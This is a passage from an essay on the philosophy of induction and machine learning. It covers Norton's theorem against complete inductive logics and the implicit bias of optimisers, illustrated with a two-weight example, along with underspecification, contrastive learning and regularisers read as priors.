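Simple hypothetico-deductive confirmation shows how little this leaves. On this account, evidence E supports a hypothesis H whenever H entails E, and there are no degrees of support. Refining the atoms never changes whether E supports H, but every hypothesis that entails the evidence gets the same support. We could try to add degrees by setting the strength of support at #H/#E, so that a hypothesis scores higher when it adds little to the evidence. If H has two atoms and E has four, the strength is 0.5. But it rises to 0.98 if we split one of H's atoms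 into 99, and falls to 0.02 if we instead split one of the atoms that belong only to E.

### Attempts to avoid the theorem

Some calculi of induction are successful. Norton explains that their users always add "external inductive content", meaning strengths of support that the entailments among the propositions do not determine.

Norton (2015), in *The Ideal of the Completeness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, gives an example in which a Bayesian wants to show that evidence favours simple hypotheses. There are ten simple hypotheses and 100 complicated ones. The Bayesian gives each group a total prior probability of 1/2 and spreads it evenly within the group, so each simple hypothesis has a prior of 1/20 and each complicated one has a prior of 1/200. If a simple and a complicated hypothesis fit the evidence equally well, the simple one ends up ten times as probable. Giving all 110 hypotheses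 the same prior would have removed this advantage. The probability calculus permits both choices, so the preference for simplicity came from whoever chose the priors. Norton argues only that the reason for the choice lies outside the calculation, not that the choice is wrong.

He considers several ways to avoid the need for such content.

The proof uses a very simple logic, without "all" or "some". Norton argues that it needs only two features, symmetry and the possibility of refinement, and that richer logics normally have both. In a logic with predicates such as "is red", for example, one can permute the predicates and split each into narrower ones. He doesn't prove the theorem for every richer logic, so the extension is well supported but unproven. Richer languages can also make probabilities harder to assign. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows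 that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to sentences that include arithmetic make those probabilities impossible to compute.

One might also enrich the measure of support, for instance by writing [H|E, B] for the support that evidence E gives hypothesis H against a background B. The strengths would then depend on the atom counts of three propositions, and splitting atoms could still change those counts.

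We could forbid further splitting by choosing a preferred set of atoms, such as the six faces of a die. This works, and Norton used preferred partitions in 2010 to define nontrivial logics. But in a deductively definable logic, choosing the six faces as atoms amounts to assuming that they have equal support. Our reason for assuming this is what we know about dice, which is external content. A preferred language, in which only certain propositions may serve as atoms, has the same problem.

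**Subjective priors.** Subjective Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and let each person choose the priors. This breaks the symmetry, so the theorem no longer applies. Norton replies that the resulting probabilities mix evidence with opinion and so do not measure support. Bayesians can point to theorems which show that people with different priors come to agree as evidence accumulates. However, Bayes' theorem also says that

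P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

Suppose the evidence favours H₁ by a factor of a million. Someone whose prior favoured H₂ by a factor of a billion will still think H₂ is a thousand times as probable as H₁. More evidence could change that person's mind, but for any fixed amount of evidence, some prior will outweigh it. Bayesians can exclude such priors as unreasonable, but Norton thinks the grounds for doing so would be further evidence from outside the calculation.

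In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives more weight to hypotheses generated by shorter computer programs. Norton considers this a clear case of external content, because it assumes that the world is one in which such hypotheses deserve preference, which is a contingent claim.

The defenders of this approach partly agree. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Rathmanner and Hutter, maintains that we can prove induction works if we adopt Occam's razor and assume a general bias towards structured environments. It also points out that denying structure in general would make learning futile, contrary to our experience. That is a good reply to someone who doubts that anybody can learn, but Norton doesn't doubt this. He asks what supports the assumption, and experience can support it only through another inductive inference.

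The appeal to short programs also depends on the language they are written in. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior counts as a preference for short descriptions in a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the hypotheses with the highest priors. For sequences of a fixed finite length, even Solomonoff's universal prior can match any distribution, given a suitable choice of language.

If the external content has its own supporting evidence, we could add that evidence to the domain and do a single calculation, but the theorem would then apply to the enlarged domain too. Norton concludes that the two calculations have to remain separate, with a further principle to carry results from one to the other. One such principle matches the support for an outcome to its physical chance, which people have learned in a different domain.

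### Are the premises reasonable?

Norton argues for stability because the same propositions can belong to many different algebras. If their strengths of support never converged as the algebras grew, there would be no fact about how strongly one proposition supports another. Norton writes in *What Logics of Induction are There?* that this problem would not arise if each algebra could remain isolated from the others, but an algebra can always be expanded. He considers it too strict to demand the same strengths in every algebra, so he requires only that they converge.

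Stability under every refinement is arguably still a demanding condition, since it includes refinements designed to mislead. A weaker condition would require stability only under even refinements, which split every atom into the same number of parts. The classical definition meets this condition, because an even refinement multiplies #(A & B) and #B by the same number.

However, the result then depends on the atoms one starts with. Norton adapts an example from John Maynard Keynes, in which someone from Australasia either is or is not a New Zealander. If these two possibilities are the atoms, "New Zealander" gets a support of 1/2. If the atoms are "not a New Zealander", "North Islander" and "South Islander", it gets 2/3. Refining the atoms evenly changes neither value. So the weaker condition allows nontrivial logics, but someone must still choose the initial atoms, which again requires a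 preferred partition.

Completeness is easier to give up. Few people who use statistics would claim that their calculations contain all the reasons for their assumptions, and Norton says that the theorem matters little to them. He is arguing against the view that inductive inference is only following a certain calculus. The statistician Bruno de Finetti, for example, held that induction reduces to probability. Norton compares the importance of his result for inductive logic to that of Gödel's theorem for arithmetic, though he calls the result "rather banal". His alternative, the material theory of induction, relies on facts about each domain.

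The step from completeness to deductive definability is more open to dispute. Norton assumes that the only resources inside a set of propositions are their entailments, but propositions also have meanings. "This animal has hooves" and "this animal is standing on grass" describe different kinds of property, and one might think that this difference affects what they support without any help from outside. The theorem does not refute this view. However, anyone who holds it would still need a rule for which kinds of property matter and how much, and it is hard to see how they could defend that rule without relying on experience of animals and grass, which Norton would count as external content.

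### What carries over to machine learning

Norton's theorem is about propositions and support, so applying it to machine learning requires interpretation. The most natural interpretation takes the atoms to be all possible functions from inputs to labels. The training data are then the disjunction of the functions that fit them, and [h|data] is the support that the data give a function h.

In the example of cows and camels, both the shape rule and the ground rule fit every training photograph. Swapping these two atoms and leaving all the others alone preserves every entailment. A deductively definable logic must therefore support both rules equally. The same holds for any two functions that fit the data, so this version of the argument doesn't require stability or continuity. This is consistent with premise P3 of the sceptical argument, that an objective computed only from the training data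 gives all these functions the same score.

A real learner is not deductively definable. Sharing weights in a convolutional network can make one of the two rules easier to learn than the other. So can encoding a photograph as a grid, which puts neighbouring points of the scene next to each other. Neither choice is an entailment among propositions about labels. The loss can also carry content. If the labels are numbers and the true label is 0, squared error penalizes a prediction of 9 more than a prediction of 1, while a loss that only counts mistakes penalizes both equally.

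The choice of labels can have much the same effect as splitting an atom. Suppose an engineer replaces the label "cow" with 99 labels for different breeds and keeps a single label for camels. A classifier that starts with the same probability for every label would initially assign a probability of 0.99 to an animal being a cow. Training on labelled photographs would normally correct this starting probability, which came from how the engineer chose the labels.

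So the theorem is consistent with a network learning. On this interpretation, the choices of architecture, encoding and loss carry inductive content that the training data cannot supply. The theorem doesn't determine how much content each choice must carry, or limit how much of it designers can move into the objective. For example, Wilson's penalty on high powers of x puts external content into the objective, because the penalty depends on which coefficient belongs to which power.

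Norton's proof bears mainly on Reading 3, the question of justification. The reason to trust the rule a learner ends up with has to come from outside the task, but "outside" is relative to the domain, so the reason could come from other data. For example, if photographs from many countries show that animals keep their shape when they move to new ground, this supports a preference for shape in the next task. But if we combine all the photographs into one dataset, the reason to trust an inference from the whole dataset must again come from outside it.

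Norton's external content could naturally enter through the model that Sterkenburg and Grünwald treat as an input to ERM. They also draw a parallel between their account and philosophical work that treats induction as local. The comparison with Norton is not exact, because an algorithm that takes only data can still have a built-in bias, whereas a deductively definable logic has none.

### Comparison with the no-free-lunch theorems

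Wolpert's theorem averages a learner's error over all possible targets. Norton instead starts from the symmetry of the propositions and asks which measures of support are compatible with it. He does this without averaging or making any assumption about how probable the targets are.

Even so, a version of the counting result follows from the symmetry theorem. In the example with 19 inputs and 19 labels, the atoms can be the 19¹⁹ functions. Swapping each function that gives input 0 the label 0 with the otherwise identical function that gives it the label 9 leaves the three observations unchanged, so in any deductively definable logic they must support the two labels equally. The same is true for any other two labels.

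Suppose we split the identity function into 19¹⁶ atoms by adding details unrelated to the labels, such as where a pointer stopped on a finely divided dial. On the classical definition, the support for label 0 at input 0 then rises from 1/19 to about 0.53. The equal treatment of labels therefore depended on counting each whole function as a single atom.

This strengthens the case against Wolpert's uniform weighting. Equal weights look neutral only after someone has decided what to count, and a different decision gives different weights. But it doesn't support the view that data alone could favour a prediction, because any other choice of weights needs a reason too.

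Critics can answer Wolpert by rejecting his uniform weighting, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald do, but Norton's proof has no such premise. If his critics give up completeness, they accept his conclusion that some content must come from outside. If they give up stability, they have to explain how evidence can support a hypothesis to a definite degree when that degree changes with every new way of dividing up the possibilities.

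## What minimising a loss leaves undecided

A training objective assigns a number to every setting of a model's parameters. If many settings share the lowest number, which one the model ends up with depends on something else in the training procedure. The counting result and Norton's theorem show in general terms that the data cannot determine this. A model with two weights is small enough to show which part of the procedure does.

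### One training example and two weights

Take the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a single training example, the input (1, 2) with the label 5. The squared error is

L(w) = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²,

which is zero for every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The pairs (1, 2), (0, 2.5) and (5, 0) all fit the example perfectly. For the new input (2, −1), they predict 0, −2.5 and 10.

Suppose gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. The gradient of the loss is

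2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2).

The bracket is a single number, so every update is a multiple of the training input (1, 2), and the weights stay on the line through the origin and (1, 2). That line crosses the zero-loss line at (1, 2). Because the two lines are perpendicular, this is also the zero-loss point closest to the origin, so gradient descent has found the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, √(w₁² + w₂²). The loss has no term that penalises a large norm. A designer who wanted the smallest sum of absolute values, |w₁| + |w₂|, would choose (0, 2.5), where the sum is 2.5 instead of 3.

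The input (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), so no update can change the model's prediction for it. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, the model predicts 0 for this input both before and after training. If it starts from (3, 0), the weights end at (3.4, 0.8), and the model predicts 6 both before and after. The two runs use the same data, objective, hypothesis class and optimiser but generalise differently. So for this model, the answer to reading 2, whether the objective determines the inductive bias, is no.

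A different optimiser also gives a different answer from the same start. At each step, coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. That weight is always w₂ here, so coordinate descent ends at (0, 2.5). Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount and ends at about (1.67, 1.67). Adam, a popular optimiser for large networks, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's past gradients. The gradients for w₂ are always twice those for w₁, and the division removes this difference. Adam therefore ends at the same point as sign descent, if we ignore the tiny constant it adds to avoid dividing by zero.

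### The same functions with different parameters

We can even keep gradient descent and the starting function, and change only how we write the weights. Let

w₁ = u₁² − v₁² and w₂ = u₂² − v₂².

Any pair of weights can take this form, so the hypothesis class is unchanged. All four new parameters start at the same value α, so both weights start at zero, and training takes very small steps.

The gradient with respect to u₂ is now 2u₂ times the gradient with respect to w₂. Each u therefore grows at a rate proportional to its size, while each v shrinks. The second input is twice the first, so the constant of proportionality for u₂ is twice that for u₁. By the time u₁ has grown by a factor of k, u₂ has grown by a factor of k².

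With α = 0.01, u₂ has to grow by a factor of 158, to about 1.58, to bring w₂ close to 2.5. In the same time u₁ grows only by a factor of √158, to about 0.126, so w₁, its square, is still only about 0.016 when the loss reaches zero. A larger α requires less growth, so u₂ outgrows u₁ by less and the result is closer to that of ordinary gradient descent.

| Training procedure | Final weights | Prediction for (2, −1) |
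|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 6 |
| Coordinate descent from (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) | −2.5 |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (1.667, 1.667) | 1.67 |
| Differences of squares, α = 1 | (0.925, 2.038) | −0.19 |
| Differences of squares, α = 0.1 | (0.155, 2.423) | −2.11 |
| Differences of squares, α = 0.01 | (0.016, 2.492) | −2.46 |

All seven procedures reach zero loss. If the label depends on the second feature alone, the sparse solutions near (0, 2.5) are the good ones, but the training example does not show this. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that a rule for breaking ties among functions that fit amounts to an inductive bias. In the lower three rows, that rule is a choice of notation and a starting value.

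Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) discuss the same effect for matrices in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. If one writes a weight matrix as a product of two matrices and starts both near zero, gradient descent on the squared error tends towards solutions with a low nuclear norm, the matrix counterpart of a small sum of absolute values. Earlier researchers had conjectured this for infinitesimal starting values and steps, and others then proved it under an extra condition on the data.

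### Theorems for linear models

The two-weight example illustrates a general fact about linear models with fewer training examples than weights. If gradient descent on the squared error reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss point closest to where it started. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that this holds for any step size, and whether each step uses all the examples or a random few. If training starts from zero, it also holds with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

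They extended the result to mirror descent, a family of optimisers that replace Euclidean distance with another measure of distance. Mirror descent ends at the zero-loss point closest to the start by that measure. They also found that some optimisers don't follow such a rule. Steepest descent in a given norm does not generally reach the closest solution in that norm, even with infinitesimal steps, and coordinate descent can miss the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. On the training input (1, 2), they got different solutions from one optimiser by changing only its step size, and from another by changing its momentum.

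Engineers usually train classifiers with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−u), where u is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. This loss approaches zero as u grows but never reaches it. So if a linear rule classifies all the training examples correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and the predicted label depends only on the direction in which they grow.

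Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction approaches the one with the largest margin. A classifier's margin is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. Their theorem assumes

- a linear model and data that some linear rule separates perfectly,
- a smooth, decreasing loss whose slope falls off exponentially, as that of the logistic loss does, and
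- a fixed step size below a certain limit.

The starting point can be anything.

To see why the margin matters, suppose the loss is exactly e^−u. An example with u = 10 then contributes e⁵, or about 148, times as much to the gradient as one with u = 15. As the weights grow, the differences in u grow too, and soon only the examples nearest the boundary have any effect. The updates move the boundary as far from these examples as possible.

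After t steps, the distance from the best direction has usually shrunk like 1/log t, much more slowly than the loss, which is of order 1/t. Halving that distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence helps explain why classifiers often improve long after they have stopped making mistakes on the training data.

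For the logistic and similar losses, the correspondence between optimiser and norm does hold. Gunasekar and colleagues proved for the exponential loss that steepest descent in any norm maximises the margin in that norm, if the steps are small enough. In the two-weight model, suppose the input (1, 2) now has the label +1. Gradient descent ends up in the direction (1, 2), coordinate descent in the direction (0, 1), and sign descent in the direction (1, 1). Their outputs for the input (2, −1) are zero, negative and positive respectively, so coordinate descent and sign descent give it opposite labels.

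These theorems also show how the objective influences the implicit bias. The starting point of gradient descent permanently affects the solution with the squared error, but with the logistic loss its effect fades as the weights grow. The effect can persist with other optimisers, such as AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam that divides each step by the accumulated size of all past gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that this sum stays bounded, so the starting point and the step size can still affect the final direction of the weights.

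### Deep networks

Theory for deep networks is more fragmentary. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) points out that most theorems apply to one kind of network at a time and often assume that training converges. A network's architecture matters even when its units are linear. *Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization* (2026) notes that convolutional and fully connected linear networks can represent the same functions, yet gradient descent can find a different one in each.

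The broadest recent results are for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Lyu and Li showed in 2019 that gradient descent on such networks also tends to increase the margin. *Position* (2026) cites their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR, in which the margin kept growing after the training error reached zero. Tsilivis and colleagues extended the theory to steepest descent in other norms in 2025.

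Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied optimisers that people use to train large models. They proved that Adam tends to maximise the margin relative to the largest single parameter. Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix and makes its update equally strong in all directions. It tends to maximise the margin relative to the spectral norm, which is the most that any layer's matrix can stretch a vector. Gradient descent with momentum tends to maximise the margin relative to the Euclidean norm. So with the same network, data and loss, the choice among these optimisers changes which solution training approaches. Their experiments agreed with the theory.

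The result requires a task with two classes and a network that eventually classifies every training example correctly, by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero. The learning rate must decay in a particular way, and the direction of the parameters must converge. The network's units must be smooth, which excludes the common ReLU unit (it outputs the larger of its input and zero) but allows powers of it. Even then, the solution only satisfies the conditions for a local optimum, so its margin may not be the largest possible.

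Some of these biases are fragile. Earlier work found that Adam maximises the Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does, but that analysis included the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As the gradients vanish, this constant dominates the denominator, and Adam behaves much like gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out because, in practice, training stops long before it matters. *Watch Your Step* (2026) argues that Adam's bias depends on the learning-rate schedule, and *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) argues that Muon can lose its preference for the spectral norm. An engineer therefore can't count on getting a particular bias just by choosing an optimiser.

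### Models with the same loss

The theorems mostly describe training that reaches zero error on a fixed dataset. Language models rarely reach it, because no model can predict the next word of ordinary text with certainty. Enough text might therefore leave only one solution. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They used artificial languages with known probabilities, so they could generate unlimited text and calculate the lowest possible loss.

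One of their languages came from a random grammar. They trained networks to fill in a hidden word, then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal features to identify grammatical categories in the sentence. They compared three models whose losses were all close to 3.196, the lowest possible.

| Model | Loss on hidden words | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 235 million parameters, normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
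| The same transformer, adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

A model can predict perfectly without having features that are useful for anything else. For example, a hypothetical look-up table whose features are simply the correct probabilities would have the best loss, even though its features would be the worst for other tasks.

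In the adversarial comparison, Liu and colleagues added a second training goal meant to spoil the features without affecting the loss. The two transformers had the same loss but different objectives, which makes the comparison less clean. Their other comparisons avoid this problem. When they kept training a model after its loss had levelled off, its accuracy on the later tasks kept rising. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, even though a small network can be copied into a large one without changing what it computes. The differences were 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on their three artificial languages.

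They attribute these gains to flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to its parameters barely raise the loss. The flatter models in their experiments did better, and they proved that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few random examples, drifts towards flatter solutions. Even a perfect language model can't predict every word with certainty, so the random examples keep changing its parameters after the loss has stopped falling. The proof is for very small steps of plain stochastic gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

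Two of the models in the saturated regime compute nearly the same probabilities but differ in how easily a further learner can use their features. This shows that the loss does not determine what a model is good for. However, Liu and colleagues tested the models mainly on text from the training distribution, so the results are only indirect evidence about predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, ran a larger experiment that is closer to current practice. They trained language models with between 130 million and 3 billion parameters on mixtures of web text, mathematics, code and other sources. The usual objective is the average loss over these sources. A minimum of this average can lie close to the minimum for each source or far from all of them, and the average loss can be the same in both cases. At each step, their optimiser makes several small moves,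 each on a randomly chosen source, and uses the total displacement as its gradient. This favours parameter values where the gradients for the different sources point in the same direction.

Chen and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model had nearly the same training loss as with the standard optimiser, but it improved by 15% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 8% on harder mathematics problems and by 4% on a programming test. This is the strongest evidence here that implicit bias matters for realistic language models. But they built the optimiser to have this preference, so one could equally describe the preference as a hidden term in the objective, which blurs the line between implicit bias and objective. Their proof that the preference helps also assumes that later tasks come from the same distribution as the training sources, which cannot be checked from the training loss.

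Smaller studies confirm that a model's loss only partly predicts its performance on other tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters that differ only in the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training. A lower loss usually went with better results on later tasks, but some models with similar losses had different results, and some with a lower loss did worse. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) describes two 130-million-parameter models whose losses differed by 0.017 and whose average accuracy on seven tasks was almost the same, 41.7% and 42.0%. Models this small are close to guessing on several of those tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger ones.

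### Contrastive learning

The same gap appears when networks learn from unlabelled images. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of one picture, such as two different crops, and dissimilar representations to copies of different pictures. Engineers then train a simple classifier on those representations. They hope that pictures of cows will have similar representations, although the network is never given the label "cow".

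*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022), by Saunshi and colleagues, examines the case in which altered copies of different pictures never coincide. Suppose a network places cows together and camels together, and we swap the representations of one cow picture and one camel picture, along with those of their copies. Each picture's copies are still together and the set of representations is unchanged, so the loss is the same, which is an instance of Norton's symmetry in a working machine-learning method. After many such swaps, the cows and camels are so mixed that a simple classifier can no longer separate them.

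Real networks usually do much better than these scrambled solutions, so something other than the loss must rule them out. The architecture may play a part. Saunshi and colleagues compared architectures and, according to Liu and colleagues, found that a convolutional network (ResNet) could do better on the later task than a transformer or another less specialised network when the images had been modified. Saunshi and colleagues also subtracted the average representation of each class, which gave worse results at the same loss, although Liu and colleagues object that this in effect alters the architecture.

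*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) shows that a network of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and leaves out many others. More data doesn't necessarily help. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) studies whether contrastive training can recover the hidden quantities that generated the data, such as an object's position, while preserving the distances between them. If the training pairs are not diverse enough, the objective alone cannot do this with any amount of data, and the architecture has to supply the missing constraints. Better-chosen pairs reduce what the architecture must supply, so the objective still has some role.

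### The same training run with different seeds

Even together, the objective, architecture and optimiser may not determine how a network generalises. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* with BERT, then one of the best language models. They trained 100 copies of the same pretrained model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs differed only in the random starting values of the final classifier and the random order of the training examples.

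The 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs such as "The cow chased the camel" and "The camel chased the cow", which contain the same words but do not imply each other. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A model that relies on shared words gets every such pair wrong, while one that uses word order can get them right. Both strategies fit the training data, much as the shape rule and the ground rule both fit photographs of cows on grass.

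Later work by Juneja and colleagues suggests that the models had found two distinct kinds of solution. When they grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low loss connected them, they got nearly the same two groups as when they sorted them by performance on sentences with shared words. The random seed apparently determined which region of low loss a model ended up in. McCoy and colleagues concluded that more consistent results might require models with stronger inductive biases.

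D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it yields models with equal test scores that behave differently on other data. To tell such models apart, an engineer needs a further test that represents the conditions in which the model will be used.

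BERT is now an old model, and few similar experiments have been done on recent ones. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained language models with three random seeds, and notes that such comparisons are rare for large models because of their cost. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) used five seeds on standard language tasks. On COPA, a test of reasoning about causes, accuracy across seeds had a variance of 12.83, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points.

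Some of this variation may come from the test and not from the models, because a small test set contains questions that happen to suit one model or another. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates the two effects by training two versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller version's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on unlimited test data. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs really did differ. McCoy and colleagues found a range of 66 points, which is far too wide to be an accident of the test questions. That range is also so much larger than the variation in either BERT version that it suggests ordinary test data reveal only a small part of the variation between seeds.

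### Networks found by random search

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues challenged the idea that the optimiser is mostly responsible when a network generalises well. They used a method that has no optimiser in the usual sense. It draws all the parameters at random, checks whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until one does. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as "guess and check". Chiang and colleagues reported that it generalised about as well as gradient descent and did better as networks became wider.

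Guess and check draws parameters at random, whereas the statistician in the counting argument drew functions with equal probability. Many parameter settings can produce the same function, so if well-behaved functions correspond to far more settings than badly behaved ones, a randomly drawn network that fits the data will probably be well behaved. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the preference for well-behaved functions comes from the architecture and the distribution of the random draws, and the objective only filters out the networks that don't fit.

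Researchers dispute whether the hypothesis is true in general. Peleg and Hein argued that Chiang and colleagues' experiments had confounding factors. In their own experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, most clearly for wide networks, and extra width helped only gradient descent.

The two-weight model shows how guess and check can fail. Suppose we draw w₁ and w₂ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and keep a pair if it closely fits the training example, whose input is (1, 2). Among the pairs we keep, the prediction for (2, −1) still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, the same as before we looked at the data. This is because (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), so fitting the training example doesn't constrain the prediction there.

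Alexander and colleagues proved a similar result for matrix factorisation, in which a chain of matrices has to reconstruct an unknown matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries. The unknown matrix is simple in that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. They tested on sums perpendicular to all those in the training data. As the matrices in the chain get wider, guess and check becomes no better than a random draw that ignores the training data, whereas gradient descent is known to generalise well in some of these cases. But as the chain gets longer, guess and check improves until it recovers the unknown matrix perfectly. The width result covers linear and certain non-linear units, while the depth result covers only linear units with suitably scaled random draws.

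Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, reached a more favourable conclusion for networks of ReLU units. They assume that a small network, with width w and depth d, closely approximates the true function. A much larger network, with width W and depth D, can imitate the small one in an enormous number of ways, because most of its extra parameters can take many values without affecting the output. These imitations outnumber the bad networks that fit the data by luck. With n training examples, the probability that a random fitting network makes an error on a new input is at most of the order of

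w × d × W × D / n,

leaving aside logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs.

For example, let the small network have width 10 and depth 3, and the large one width 1,000 and depth 10. The product of these four numbers is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights between its hidden layers. So the number of examples needed depends much less on the large network's size than its parameter count would suggest. Madhow and Wang also allow for some wrong labels in the training data, but their bound is then weak for wide networks.

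The two theoretical results are compatible because Madhow and Wang's bound grows in proportion to W, so for a fixed amount of data it gives no guarantee once the network is wide enough. Together, the results suggest that architecture can sometimes account for effects usually credited to gradient descent, depending on the width, the depth and the type of unit. Neither result gives the objective a larger role. Madhow and Wang also assume that new inputs come from the training distribution, so their theorem, like the guarantee for ERM, leaves open whether a network has learned the shape rule or the ground rule.

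## Writing a preference into the objective

In the two-weight example, the loss left a whole line of solutions tied, and the optimiser broke the tie. A designer who wants to make that choice deliberately can add a second term to the objective:

loss on the data + λR(w).

The regulariser R assigns a penalty to each setting of the weights w, and the number λ controls how much the penalty counts relative to the fit. When λ is very small, the penalty mainly affects which setting the learner chooses among those that fit the data about equally well.

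In the example, a perfect fit requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. As λ shrinks towards zero, the penalty w₁² + w₂² leads to (1, 2), the same solution that gradient descent reached from zero. The penalty |w₁| + |w₂| leads to (0, 2.5), the solution of coordinate descent, and a penalty on the larger of |w₁| and |w₂| leads to (1.67, 1.67), the solution of sign descent. A penalty can also reproduce the effect of a different starting point: (w₁ − 3)² + w₂² leads to (3.4, 0.8), where gradient descent from (3, 0) ended. For this model, then, each of these preferences could have come from the objective instead of the optimiser.

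### A penalty as a prior

Bayes' theorem gives penalties an interpretation. The probability of the weights after seeing the data is

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) × p(w),

where p(w) is the prior. The most probable weights maximise the right-hand side, so they minimise its negative logarithm,

−log p(data | w) − log p(w).

The first term is the usual loss, which is the log loss for a classifier and, up to constants, the squared error for numerical labels with normally distributed noise. The second term depends only on the weights, so it acts as a penalty.

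If each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², then −log p(w) equals Σwⱼ²/(2τ²) plus a constant, which is the penalty used in weight decay. A smaller variance gives a stronger penalty. A Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails, gives a penalty proportional to Σ|wⱼ|. Wilson's polynomial penalty, Σγʲwⱼ², corresponds to a normal prior whose variance shrinks by a factor of γ with each power of x.

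The derivation also works in reverse. Any penalty λR defines a prior proportional to e^(−λR(w)), as long as the total is finite. So for someone who wants the single most probable setting of the weights, choosing a penalty amounts to choosing a prior. (A full Bayesian would average the predictions of all settings, which can give different answers.)

However, such a penalty applies to the weights, and the same function can have different weights under different parameterizations. Take the earlier rewriting w₁ = u₁² − v₁² and w₂ = u₂² − v₂². The smallest value of u₁² + v₁² that produces a given w₁ is |w₁|. A squared penalty on the new parameters is therefore an absolute-value penalty on the old ones, and the solution with the smallest penalty changes from (1, 2) to (0, 2.5). The functions a penalty favors depend on how the architecture turns parameters into functions.

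### Penalising changes that should not matter

Many useful preferences are about inputs. An engineer may know that a cow is still a cow when it moves to the left of the picture. Data augmentation puts this into the training set by adding altered copies of each picture with the original label. With the squared error, the average loss over the copies splits exactly into two parts:

average of (prediction − label)² = (average prediction − label)² + variance of the predictions.

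For example, let the label be 1 and the predictions for two copies be 1 and 0.6. The squared errors are 0 and 0.16, which average 0.08. The squared error of the average prediction, 0.8, accounts for 0.04 of this, and the variance of the predictions accounts for the other 0.04. So augmentation penalizes different predictions for the copies, even though the objective has no explicit term for this.

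The engineer has to know which changes to an image don't affect its label. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 when shifted, but turning it upside down makes it a 9. Pasting cows onto sand would penalise a rule that identifies animals by the ground they stand on, but an engineer would only do this after deciding that the ground is irrelevant.

A symmetry penalty makes the same demand in a separate term, such as the squared difference between the outputs for an input and its altered copy. It has its own λ and needs no labels. (Penalties can also compare whole data sources, as the one proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues does.)

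Maciej Glowacki tested a symmetry penalty on particle physics data in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*. His classifiers had to tell whether a jet, a spray of particles in a collider, came from a gluon or a W boson. The penalty was based on Lorentz symmetry, which means that the laws of physics are the same for observers who face different directions or move at different constant speeds. Imperfect detectors break this symmetry in the data, so an architecture that strictly enforces it may be too restrictive. Glowacki instead computed how each jet would look to a randomly moving observer, and added to the loss 0.1 times the mean squared difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and transformed jets.

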